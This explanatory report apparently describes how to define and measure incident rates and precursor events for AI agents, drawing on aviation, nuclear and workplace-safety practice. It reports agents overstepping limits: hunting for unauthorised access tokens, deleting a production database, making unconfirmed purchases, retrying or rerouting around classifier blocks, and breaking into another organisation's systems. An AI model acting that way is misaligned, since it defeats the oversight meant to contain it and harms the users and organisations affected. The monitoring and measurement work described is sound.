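Suppose an agent triggers 20 events in a month, each with a different user. During that month, 1,000 users ran 10,000 sessions, containing 200,000 tool calls and 5,000 hours of agent work. The events affected 2 per cent of users, 0.2 per cent of sessions and 0.01 per cent of tool calls, and happened 4 times per 1,000 hours of agent work. All four figures are correct, so a company that wanted to sound reassuring could report only the share of tool calls.

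The denominator also affects the trend. If users run half as many sessions the next month, each twice as long, with the same total work and the same 20 events, the rate per session doubles while the rates per tool call and per hour stay the same.

Airlines can usually count events per flight, because a flight normally has one take-off and one landing however long it lasts. AI sessions vary more, so a quick question and a long overnight job shouldn't count as equal exposure. In Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long the agent works on each turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

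It makes sense to choose the unit in which the event can occur. Misuse of a password can happen at any tool call, so a rate per tool call is a reasonable start, and a rate per permission error might be better. For signs of suicidal intent, the person is at risk, so a rate per user is more informative. The monitor's error rates must then use the same unit. If a monitor falsely flags 0.01 per cent of messages, a user who sends 100 messages in a week has about a 1 per cent chance of a false flag, assuming the errors are independent.

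Public incident collections usually have no denominator. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that because exposure is rarely recorded, counts of AI failures are not rates. They want registries to publish the number of deployed systems, hours of work or tool calls alongside incidents. Without those figures, a doubling of reported incidents could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that people use it twice as much, or that journalists have become more interested in it.

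### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known rates of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

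OpenAI measures how often sensitive conversations occur in real traffic, using written guides that describe such conversations and that outside mental health experts reviewed. It reports that 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Its figure for users counts only explicit signs, so dividing one figure by the other does not show how often an affected user mentions suicide.

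OpenAI doesn't give its system's recall or false-alarm rate alongside these estimates. If the system wrongly flagged 0.07 per cent of users each week, false alarms alone would account for the whole psychosis and mania figure. Some of the flagged cases are probably real, since such symptoms exist in any large population, but readers can't estimate how many without the false-alarm rate. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and says that small differences in measurement can significantly change the results. The estimates could also be too low, because some people in distress give no sign of it in writing.

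The post reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. They were judging whether the model's responses were desirable, not whether users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, so this figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the estimates. Their disagreement does show that even experts can't supply perfectly consistent labels for training or testing a monitor.

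OpenAI describes the rates as its best current estimates and warns that later measurements may not be directly comparable. The rates apply to October 2025 and the version of GPT-5 then in use, and can serve as a baseline for later models only if OpenAI measures those models in the same way.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's figures on Claude Code avoid some of these difficulties because software can log many acts of supervision without interpreting text. Working out what the recorded acts mean is harder.

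Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

The number of interruptions is a poor measure of an agent's misbehaviour without the reasons for them. Anthropic's explanation for the rise in interruptions is that newcomers approve actions one by one and have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when they need to. Experienced users' tasks may also be harder. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to provide missing technical context or corrections.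 In another 7 per cent, users had enough help to carry on by themselves.

Approvals are also ambiguous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate isn't alarming in itself. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command in a study of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6 per cent rejected it. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than real users would, but the rejection rate is so low that an approval in a log can't be taken as evidence that somebody checked the request.

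The 97 per cent also leaves out people who never see a request. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and many users have set rules that automatically approve whole classes of commands.

Another comparison in the same post has an even narrower denominator, covering only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. Among these, serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. The rates across all sessions are presumably far lower.

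Anthropic's API figures depend on a model's judgement. Claude rated 998,481 tool calls, of which 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Manual checks showed that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

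### When the trend breaks

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. Because the classifier now makes decisions that users would have made, a change in the approval rate after that date may not show whether users have become more careful. Before then, Anthropic had published approval rates of 93 and 97 per cent in separate posts, but without enough detail to establish a trend.

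A new model version can change how often an event occurs, which is usually what a company wants to know, and how well the monitor works. A monitor tested on one model's sessions may miss the same behaviour when another model does it differently. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its sources of information or its tools change, and that developers should retest the affected parts.

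Replacing a monitor can create an apparent trend even when the agents' behaviour has not changed. In the earlier example, the true rate is 0.11 per cent and recall is 90 per cent. If a new monitor raises specificity from 99.7 to 99.8 per cent and recall stays the same, the flagged rate falls by a quarter, from 0.40 to 0.30 per cent.

The users also change. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, while the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that the larger and more varied group of users may be part of the reason. Comparing similar users doing similar work would help separate the effect of new users from a change in the agent, provided the records show who the users are and what they were doing.

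When the company changes its monitor, it can run the old and new versions on the same sessions for a few weeks and measure the difference. It should avoid releasing a new model during those weeks, or at least record which model produced each session. It can also rescore old sessions with the new monitor if it still has them. A company that deletes its records after 30 days has to arrange the overlap before it switches off the old monitor.

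## Which events in AI use could be defined the same way?

A rule for finding the agent that came across a password and used it to delete a folder needs the same parts as a rule for finding a long flare: a search window, a measurement, a threshold, a confirmation condition and severity levels.

The three definitions below are illustrations, not industry standards, though published work supports parts of each. Their thresholds come from the same kinds of sources that EOFDM uses in aviation: a hard limit, an operating rule and the spread of past data. The link between each event and the serious failure named for it is a hypothesis, which a company would have to test against later outcomes.

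| | Access violation (hard limit) | Unapproved irreversible action (operating rule) | Persistence after a block (past data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search window | Every tool call in the session, including calls by helper agents | From the user's request until the action runs | From a block or refusal until the user's next message or the end of the session |
| Measurement | Number of calls that use a password, account, machine or file outside the session's written access list | Number of actions on the deployer's "ask first" list that ran without an approval covering both the action and its target | Number of further attempts to get the blocked result |
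| Threshold | One | One | The number that only 1 in 1,000 blocked sessions exceeded in a fixed reference month |
| Confirmation condition | The target system's own log shows the call, and a reviewer finds no message granting access | The log shows that the action took effect, and a reviewer finds no approval | A reviewer agrees that the attempts had the same aim as the blocked action |
| Level 0 | The target system refused the call | Someone can fully undo the effect | The agent only repeated itself |
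| Level 1 | The agent read something outside its access | Permanent loss within the user's own project | The agent tried other routes, and all of them failed |
| Level 2 | The agent changed something outside its access | Permanent loss on a system that other people rely on | The agent disguised an attempt or looked for another password |
| Level 3 | The agent changed or copied data on a live system or at another organisation | Company-wide loss or disclosure | An attempt succeeded |
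| Serious failure | Intrusion or data theft | Loss or exposure of vital data | The agent defeats a safeguard meant to contain it |
| Innocent explanations | Outdated access list, permission given outside the session, authorised security test | Standing permission, disposable test data, approval given elsewhere | Mistaken block, broken tool, a user who asked the agent to keep trying |

### Acting outside the access it was given

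An access limit can be exact. If a session may use only one folder and one account, any call to a second account breaks the limit, so the threshold can be a single call.

Anthropic has published the default boundary for Claude Code's auto mode, which trusts only the code repository in which the agent is working. More than twenty default rules specify what the classifier should block, including searches through stored passwords for one that works. In Anthropic's log of internal incidents, one agent hit a login error partway through a task and searched configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. These sources support the idea of a written boundary and show what crossing it looks like, but the four severity levels are only a suggestion.

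The search window includes helper agents because a main agent often delegates part of its work to them. Inside a helper's session, the main agent's instruction appears where a user's message normally would, so any task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it, and reviews the helper's full history of actions when the results come back.

Tests can inflate the count of events. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, according to the trade outlet SecurityBrief. Many came from staff deliberately attacking the system to test it, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. If staff label test sessions in advance, analysts can exclude them.

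Confirming a violation doesn't explain why the agent committed it. Anthropic lists four possible causes: the agent was overeager, it misunderstood what it was touching, an attacker planted instructions in something it read, or it was pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic says it doesn't currently see the last in practice. Each cause calls for a different remedy, so reviewers should record the cause whenever they can establish it.

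### Irreversible actions without approval

Each deployer sets its own policy on which actions need approval, as an airline does for taxi speed limits. A deployer might require approval for every payment, every message to a customer and every deletion outside a scratch folder.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known failures of this general kind. An assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live production database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

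The deployer has to write the "ask first" list before the session. If the deployer judged each case by its result, deleting a folder without asking wouldn't count as a violation when somebody happened to have a backup. Such a case belongs at level 0, because the agent would have done the same thing without a backup, and the next folder may not have one.

It is often hard to tell what a user has approved. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent set out to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

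Auto mode's classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. Yet in most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For instance, it treated an earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. This is a good reason to require an approval that covers both the action and its target, and to have a second reader check for that approval.

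The definition would also miss irreversible actions that a tired user approves without thinking. Anthropic's paid testers rejected about 17 per cent of planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests.

Irreversible actions that lack a required approval are most naturally counted as a share of all irreversible actions, which made up only 0.8 per cent of tool calls in Anthropic's API sample. If 1 per cent of irreversible actions lacked a required approval, they would make up 0.008 per cent of all tool calls.

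Published work offers more guidance on severity here than it does for access violations. Anthropic graded flagged sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Anthropic used a separate scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action, to distinguish harm the user requested from harm the agent added.

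Rabanser and colleagues likewise measure how often agents break rules separately from how bad the violations are. They give the worst violation in each task a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, average the weights over the tasks that had a violation, and multiply this by the share of tasks that had one:

risk = share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

Suppose one agent commits a low-severity violation in 10 per cent of its tasks, for a score of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. Another commits only high-severity violations, in 2.5 per cent of its tasks, and gets the same score, 0.025 × 1 = 0.025. A deployer needs to see the violation rate and the severity as well as their product to tell the two agents apart. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide rare catastrophes. They tested 15 models on two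 benchmarks, so their work supports the method of grading but doesn't show how often such violations happen in real use.

### Persistence after a block

An agent should usually try something else after a block. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. Nobody can calculate how many further attempts would be too many, but past sessions can show how many are unusual.

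Under Anthropic's fixed stopping rule, Claude Code stops acting on its own and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session. Neither of Anthropic's posts on auto mode explains how the company chose these numbers. The rule limits the damage a persistent agent can do, but as an alarm it has the same fault as a hard-landing alarm set at 2.6g. A company that counts only stopped sessions won't notice a rise in sessions with two blocks in a row. While the rule is in force, no session can reach four blocks in a row, so a threshold for consecutive blocks based on past data has to be below three.

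The deployer also needs to know how many sessions contain a block. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions did, according to Anthropic. A deployer with 100,000 sessions and the same share would have 10,000 blocked sessions. If 1 in 1,000 of those exceeded the threshold, it would have ten to read. Rates from one product may not apply to another. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks around 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, but most actions never reach the classifier because other rules already cover them.

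Mistaken blocks add up in long sessions. At the 0.4 per cent rate that Anthropic found in testing, a harmless session of 5,000 calls would have about 20 mistaken blocks, enough to trigger the stop, while a session of 50 calls would usually have none. The deployer should therefore compare sessions of similar length.

If errors were independent, the chance of three mistaken blocks in a row would be about 1 in 16 million for any given three calls. However, an agent that rephrases a harmless command may be blocked by the same error each time, so the real chance is probably much higher.

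An inconsistent classifier causes the opposite problem. Cursor ran the same cases repeatedly to look for ones that its classifier might allow six times and block four times. If each try were independent, an agent that attempted such an action up to three times would have about a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.4³) of getting through. The log might contain only one or two blocks, so the count has to include the attempt that succeeded.

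The count also depends on recognising attempts that have the same aim. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Software that compared only the commands would treat the two attempts as unrelated, so a monitor has to interpret what the agent was trying to do. Published work supports counting blocks and gives some idea of the false alarms to expect. The 1 in 1,000 threshold is borrowed from aviation practice and may not suit AI.

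### Other candidates

Several other events would be worth defining, though each has a weakness that a company should deal with first.

| Candidate | What to record | Main weakness | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports of finished work | Claims such as "all tests pass" that the log contradicts or cannot support | An honest mistake can look like deception, and the log may not settle whether a claim is true | Measured in real coding sessions, with language models as judges |
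| User rollbacks and corrections | Messages that correct or reject the agent's work, and changes that users undo | Very common in ordinary work | Measured in real coding sessions |
| Degraded modes | Periods when the system runs with a failing tool or on a fallback | The cause is often an outside service | Proposed: Pan and colleagues suggest watching for spikes in tool errors and unusually long sessions |
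| Signs of user crisis or dependence | Messages that suggest danger to the user or unhealthy reliance on the system | Some users give no sign in writing, and heavy use alone doesn't show dependence | Measured: OpenAI has published estimates for ChatGPT |
| Clusters of dangerous requests | Groups of similar requests with a high average risk score | Many may be safety tests | Measured: Anthropic has scored clusters of API tool calls |
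| Sudden shifts in refusal rates | Share of requests the model declines, by day and model version | A new model or a change in users can shift the rate | Proposed: Pan and colleagues suggest tracking how often a system abstains, which includes refusals |

User corrections are easy to collect but make a poor alarm. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who had agreed to public logging. Users pushed back on the agent's work in 45.7 per cent of turns and interrupted it in 4.5 per cent. An alarm triggered by every pushback would go off nearly six times in an average session. Yet when a language model rated the sessions for success, 87.5 per cent scored at least 50 out of 100, so much of this pushback seems to be a normal part of the work.

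A fall in corrections isn't necessarily an improvement either. Only 59.4 per cent of the code that agents wrote was in the versions users saved, but the share was 65 per cent in sessions where the agent wrote almost all of the saved code. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agents in those sessions may have written code closer to what users wanted, or the users may have checked less.

A narrower event, such as a user undoing the agent's work, might be more informative. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study of simulated users, classifies pushback as corrections, rejections, interruptions or changes of direction, and counts undone work as a rejection. Baumann and colleagues use corrections, rejections and failure reports, and count interruptions separately. Two companies using different schemes could report different rates from identical sessions, as airlines can with long flares.

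Clusters of dangerous requests can be even harder to interpret. One of the riskiest that Anthropic found, with an average risk score of 6 out of 10, involved hiding code in apparently legitimate software to steal access keys. Anthropic believes many such cases were evaluations, but it can't see enough of its customers' systems to be sure. A growing cluster might therefore mean more crime or more safety testing.

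### When every step is allowed

A long-running agent can follow the rules at every step and still do something its deployer would never approve. Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices of up to £1,000 without approval, and overnight the agent pays one supplier £900 ten times. Each payment is within the limit, but the company has spent £9,000 that nobody agreed to.

An action-level event applies to each payment separately, so no single payment triggers it. A session-level event could compare the total paid to each supplier with the limit, and would then trigger at the second payment. It has the same parts as any other event, with the whole session as its search window and a running total as its measurement.

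Other combinations have no total to add up. An agent might have permission to read customer records, copy files into a shared folder and change who can open that folder. If it does all three, it can make the records public. This could be measured by comparing who can read the records before and after the session.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work for long periods. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but added up to an outcome nobody would approve. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue more generally that many failures are visible only in an agent's trajectory, the full record of its reasoning, actions and results. An agent may misunderstand an instruction at the first step and show no obvious sign of it until much later.

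Reading whole trajectories is difficult. Huo and colleagues note that a long task can produce more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. They also find no widely accepted standard for how thoroughly to test an agent. A company can test its session-level rules on known cases, as airlines do, but without such a standard it has no agreed way to decide when it has tested enough.

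Action-level events are still needed because a rule can often stop a forbidden action before it runs, while comparing access before and after a session finds the damage only after it has happened. Pan and colleagues recommend fixed rules that block clearly prohibited actions and a monitor that looks for sequences of ordinary actions that don't fit the task. They caution that it is still hard to tell from the log what went wrong and where.

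The definition also needs to say what counts as a single action. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of linked commands as one action. If an agent writes commands to a file and then runs the file, the classifier judges what those commands do. Otherwise an agent could get a forbidden command past the classifier by putting it in a harmless-looking script.

Session boundaries can also separate related actions. An agent may leave notes for itself and continue the next morning in a new session, which would split the ten payments into two groups of five. A search window that follows the task or the account would be better, if the deployer can link the records.

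### Where the limits come from

An A320's hard-landing limit comes from the strength of its structure, so it applies to every airline that flies the type, and no airline can raise it to improve its figures. An AI agent's limits come instead from permissions and policy. According to Anthropic's documentation, deployers of Claude Code can define which infrastructure counts as trusted, override the default rules on what to block or allow, and add points at which a person must approve. Organisations can also add rules that forbid an action even when their own users request it.

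The same action can therefore be an event at one company and ordinary work at another. Suppose two companies give the same agent the same 1,000 tasks, and it uploads files to cloud storage 40 times at each. The company that lists this storage as trusted records no access violations, while the one that keeps the default boundary records 40. Both apply their own rules correctly, and the difference in their figures comes entirely from those rules, since the agent behaved the same way at both.

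A deployer can also change its limits quickly. If it widens the access list, violations will fall even if the agent's behavior stays the same. An aircraft can't raise its own structural limit, but an agent with enough access might change its own limits, which is why auto mode's default rules forbid the agent to modify its own permissions.

AI systems that act in the physical world also have this problem to some extent. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, assumes no universal performance thresholds and points out that the same command can have different physical consequences in different circumstances. Even stopping immediately can be dangerous if a robot is balancing or carrying a load. Similarly, a software command that discards unsaved changes does no harm when there are none, so Anthropic now shows its classifier the state of the project before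 such a command runs.

One reply is that airlines also set many of their own limits, including taxi speeds and the criteria for a stable approach. This is a good reply for thresholds, because if airlines can learn from limits they wrote themselves, AI deployers may be able to as well. A written access list has an advantage over a sensor, because software can check exactly whether an account is on it, whereas the severity of the Manchester landing depended on an estimated descent rate.

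However, airlines that disagree about how long a flare may last still measure it in seconds or feet, so an analyst with both sets of recordings can apply one airline's limit to the other's flights. An analyst can't tell what was "outside the agent's access" without the access list. Deployers could reduce this difficulty by recording the facts, such as where each upload went, and keeping a copy of the access list in force at the time. An analyst could then apply the default boundary to both companies in the example and find 40 violations at each.

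## How can one tell whether a minor event predicts a serious failure?

Applying the same boundary to two companies makes their counts of access violations comparable, but it doesn't show whether those violations predict serious failures. Testing that requires a record of which sessions ended in serious failure.

### The four numbers

Suppose a company has records of 1,000,000 agent sessions. Its monitor finds an event in 2,000 of them, such as an agent using a password that nobody gave it. Twenty sessions end in a serious failure, which the company defines as the loss of vital data, and in ten of those twenty, the event came before the failure.

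| | Serious failure | No serious failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 10 | 1,990 | 2,000 |
| No event | 10 | 997,990 | 998,000 |
| Total | 20 | 999,980 | 1,000,000 |

The company needs four numbers:

- the probability of failure given the event, which is 10 / 2,000, or 0.5 per cent
- the probability of failure without the event, which is 10 / 998,000, or about 0.001 per cent
- the share of failures that the event precedes, which is 10 / 20, or 50 per cent
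- the lead time, which is how long before the failure the event occurs

A session with the event is therefore about 500 times as likely to end in failure as one without it. But failures are so rare that 199 of every 200 sessions with the event still end harmlessly. Half of all failures occur in sessions without the event.

The share of failures that an event precedes means little unless we also know how often the event occurs. An event that occurs in half of all sessions, as user corrections might, would precede about half the failures by chance. The password event occurs in only 0.2 per cent of sessions, so by chance it would precede 0.04 of the 20 failures. It preceded ten, which is too many to be luck. The estimates are still rough because there were only 20 failures. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 200 to 1,200 for the ratio and from 27 to 73 per cent for the share.

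Lead time determines how a warning can be used. Suppose that, of the ten failures that followed a minor event, six came within a minute of it and four came more than an hour later. A person who reads each alert within half an hour could have prevented at most four of the 20 failures, whereas an automatic block could have acted in all ten cases.

### How the comparison can mislead

The 500-fold ratio might have little to do with passwords. Suppose that all 2,000 events and all 20 failures happened in the company's 10,000 overnight sessions, where an agent has more time both to produce the event and to cause damage. Among overnight sessions, 10 of the 2,000 with the event failed (0.5 per cent), compared with 10 of the 8,000 without it (0.125 per cent), a ratio of 4. The event may still be worth watching, but most of the 500-fold ratio came from comparing overnight jobs with quick questions.

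Stopping a minor event before it causes harm can hide its link to serious failures. If a company stops every session in which an agent misuses a password, no failures will follow, and the misuse will look harmless. Analysts could estimate what would have happened by replaying some stopped sessions in a test environment, though an agent may behave differently there. They also need to correct the event count for monitoring errors, since false alarms make the event look less dangerous than it is.

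Hindsight is another problem, because someone who reads the log of a disaster will nearly always find something odd in it. Analysts should therefore settle the definition of a precursor first, then test it on failures they didn't use to write it.

Instead of reading a million sessions, reviewers can read all 20 failures and a random sample of 2,000 other sessions, ideally with the endings removed. In the invented case, they would find the event in ten of the failures and about four of the others. The odds of having had the event are 10 to 10 among the failures and 4 to 1,996 among the rest, which again gives a ratio of about 500. Epidemiologists call this a case-control study and use it to study rare diseases. The method requires cases, so a company that has never had a serious failure can't use it.

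### Heinrich's triangle

When serious accidents are scarce, one can study minor ones instead, on the assumption that they have the same causes. The idea goes back to Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he reported that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. People usually draw this ratio as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

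The ratio of minor to major accidents, even if accurate, doesn't imply that cutting the number of minor accidents will also reduce major ones, though many safety managers concluded that it did. Suppose a building firm has 100 minor injuries and two deaths in a year. Slips cause 90 of the minor injuries and neither death, while falls from roofs cause the other ten and both deaths. If the firm halves the number of slips, minor injuries fall by 45 per cent, but there are still two deaths.

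In *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities*, Krause (2010), who was working with seven global companies, including ExxonMobil and Shell, described a pattern in which the rate of recordable injuries (those that employers must log) had fallen over five years while the rate of serious injuries and deaths had stayed flat or risen. The paper comes from BST, a safety consultancy that advised companies on this problem, so BST had a commercial interest in a new approach. Krause later reported in the trade magazine ISHN that a joint study by BST and Mercer ORC had found that serious injuries usually have different causes from lesser ones and that only about 20 per cent of recordable injuries could have been serious.

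*The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People*, an academic study of construction injuries, describes the evidence against a fixed ratio of minor to severe injuries as very strong. It also reports key differences between their immediate causes. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig is a well-known example of a good safety record preceding a disaster. According to EHS Today's *Reducing Minor Injuries Does Not Translate to Reduction in Serious Injuries*, staff and BP officials celebrated the rig's record hours before it exploded in April 2010. One rig proves little, but the case shows that counting the wrong events can falsely reassure people about the risk of a serious failure.

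Some minor events can help predict serious failures, although critics have undermined the assumption that all of them do. Research on American mines found that less severe incidents at a mine could predict deaths there the following year, though with significant caveats. If only a fifth of minor injuries could have been serious, those are the ones to count. For an AI agent, this would mean counting misused passwords, which could lead fairly directly to an intrusion, rather than badly formatted tables, which could not, however many there were.

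### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to find events at American reactors that could have led to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats. It has tried to calculate how close each event came to causing such damage.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme to a 1978 review, which recommended that engineers analyse precursors as they appeared, and to the inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. That accident had a precursor in September 1977, when a pressure relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island eighteen months later, and this time part of the core melted.

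Operators must report certain events to the NRC. Contractors compare each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or a failed emergency pump, and screen out about 85 per cent. Analysts examine the rest, often with a simple worst-case calculation. For the few that remain, they alter a risk model of that plant to match the event. They mark the equipment that failed as failed, and leave equipment that worked or wasn't needed with a probability of failing. The model then gives the probability that the core would have been damaged.

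A simplified, invented case shows the arithmetic. A plant loses outside power, and one of its two emergency generators has already failed. The other has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and the crew then has a 10 per cent chance of not restoring power in time:

probability of core damage = 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

With both generators available, it would have been 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00025, or one-twentieth as high.

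If a generator is broken but the plant never loses outside power, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the risk while it lasted. Suppose the generator was out for 30 days, with a 0.2 per cent chance of losing outside power in that time. The risk was 0.002 × 0.005, or 10 in a million, instead of the usual 0.002 × 0.00025, or 0.5 in a million, so the fault added 9.5 in a million.

The NRC generally calls an event a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, an important precursor if it is at least one in 10,000, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. The threshold is higher for some reactor shutdowns, which keeps routine ones off the list. A real event similar to the invented one happened in February 1996 at Catawba, in South Carolina. A storm cut off outside power and both generators started, but a breaker kept one from powering its part of the plant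 for nearly two and a half hours. The event scored two in 1,000. The highest score on the list is four in ten, for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama that started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks.

Analysts can estimate the probability of core damage without a record of past cases because the individual steps are much more common than the whole accident. Engineers can count generator failures, power cuts and slow repairs separately, and the plant's design determines how they combine. In a real event, the first few steps have already happened, so analysts have to estimate only the probability of the remaining ones.

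The scores also show why a count of precursors is a poor measure of risk. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for 2024, nine from 165 operator reports and one for which there was no report. Of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk.

Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. If a generator fails its monthly test, it may have been broken since the last test it passed. If the plant's other generator was out for maintenance for five days of that month, the plant may have had no working generator on those days, although each outage looked tolerable alone.

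The scores can only be as good as the models, and most of the NRC's plant models still don't include fires inside the plant, so analysts often have to judge the contribution of fire separately. This is a serious gap because the event with the highest score on the list was a fire.

### When causes are not independent

Multiplying 0.05 by 0.1 assumes that a failed generator doesn't make the crew slower to restore power. Olive and Bieber (2019) tested a similar assumption on real flights in *Quantitative Assessments of Runway Excursion Precursors using Mode S data*. They started from a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a runway excursion. An aircraft manufacturer had used flight data to estimate some of the probabilities. It estimated, for example, that 3 per cent of flights had an excessive or unstable flight path on approach, and that crews failed to abandon an unstable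 approach 10 per cent of the time.

The tree had no figure for crews who ask to change runway late in the approach, because flight data don't record the request. Olive and Bieber looked for such changes in Mode S data, the signals that aircraft transmit to equipment on the ground. They took 1,398 landings at Toulouse in February 2017, tracked each aircraft's direction over its last eight nautical miles, and picked out the most unusual curves, which gave 51 probable late runway changes. Six of those 51 flights (about 12 per cent) also had an unusual descent, compared with 3.6 per cent of all the landings. Over six months, 64 of 387 flights with a probable late change (about 17 per cent) had an unusual descent.

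If the two problems were independent, about two of the 51 flights should have had both. Multiplying the separate probabilities would therefore understate how often the problems occur together, by a factor of about three in the February data. The rates are less informative because Olive and Bieber chose cut-offs that flagged the most extreme 2 per cent of flights on each of two measures, so they were bound to flag between 2 and 4 per cent overall. They say that experts still need to set proper thresholds. They also inferred the requests from flight paths without hearing the radio. They could not link either problem to excursions, because the signals place the touchdown only within a 12-second window.

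### What an AI version would need

To score events as the NRC does, an AI company would first have to choose an outcome to use in place of core damage. It might choose an agent breaking into another organisation's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. It would then list the barriers between each event and that outcome, and estimate how often each barrier fails.

Suppose an agent has found a password that nobody gave it. It can destroy live data only if the password works on a live system (20 per cent), a classifier misses the action (17 per cent), and nobody stops it in time (50 per cent). The score is 0.2 × 0.17 × 0.5, or 1.7 per cent. Only the 17 per cent is based on measurement. It is the miss rate that Anthropic found in 52 real cases of overstepping. If the excuse that fooled the classifier usually fools people too, so that they fail to stop the agent 90 per cent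 of the time, the score rises to 3.1 per cent.

Such dependence is probably a worse problem for AI than for reactors, because a blocked agent, unlike a broken pump, can look for another way through, and whatever gets it past one barrier may help with the next. Failure rates also have to be estimated again for each new model, while a reactor keeps much the same layout for decades. Still, a company can attack its own barriers thousands of times in tests, which is a sensible way to start estimating how often they fail, separately and together.

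### Forecasting from failures that almost happened

Testing can also show how close a model is to a failure it has not yet produced. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may comply on the thousandth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance that a query produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. This measures how close a query came to causing a failure even when the model refused, just as peak force measures how hard a landing was even when it ended safely.

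A small test contains few of the most dangerous queries, so Jones and colleagues estimate how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that among the highest scores the relationship is a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to a larger n.

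In practice, if p is the probability for the most dangerous of n queries, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose p is 0.01 per cent for the most dangerous query in 100 and 0.1 per cent for the most dangerous in 1,000. The factor is then 0.75, and the forecast is about 0.6 per cent for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and 2 per cent for the most dangerous in 100,000.

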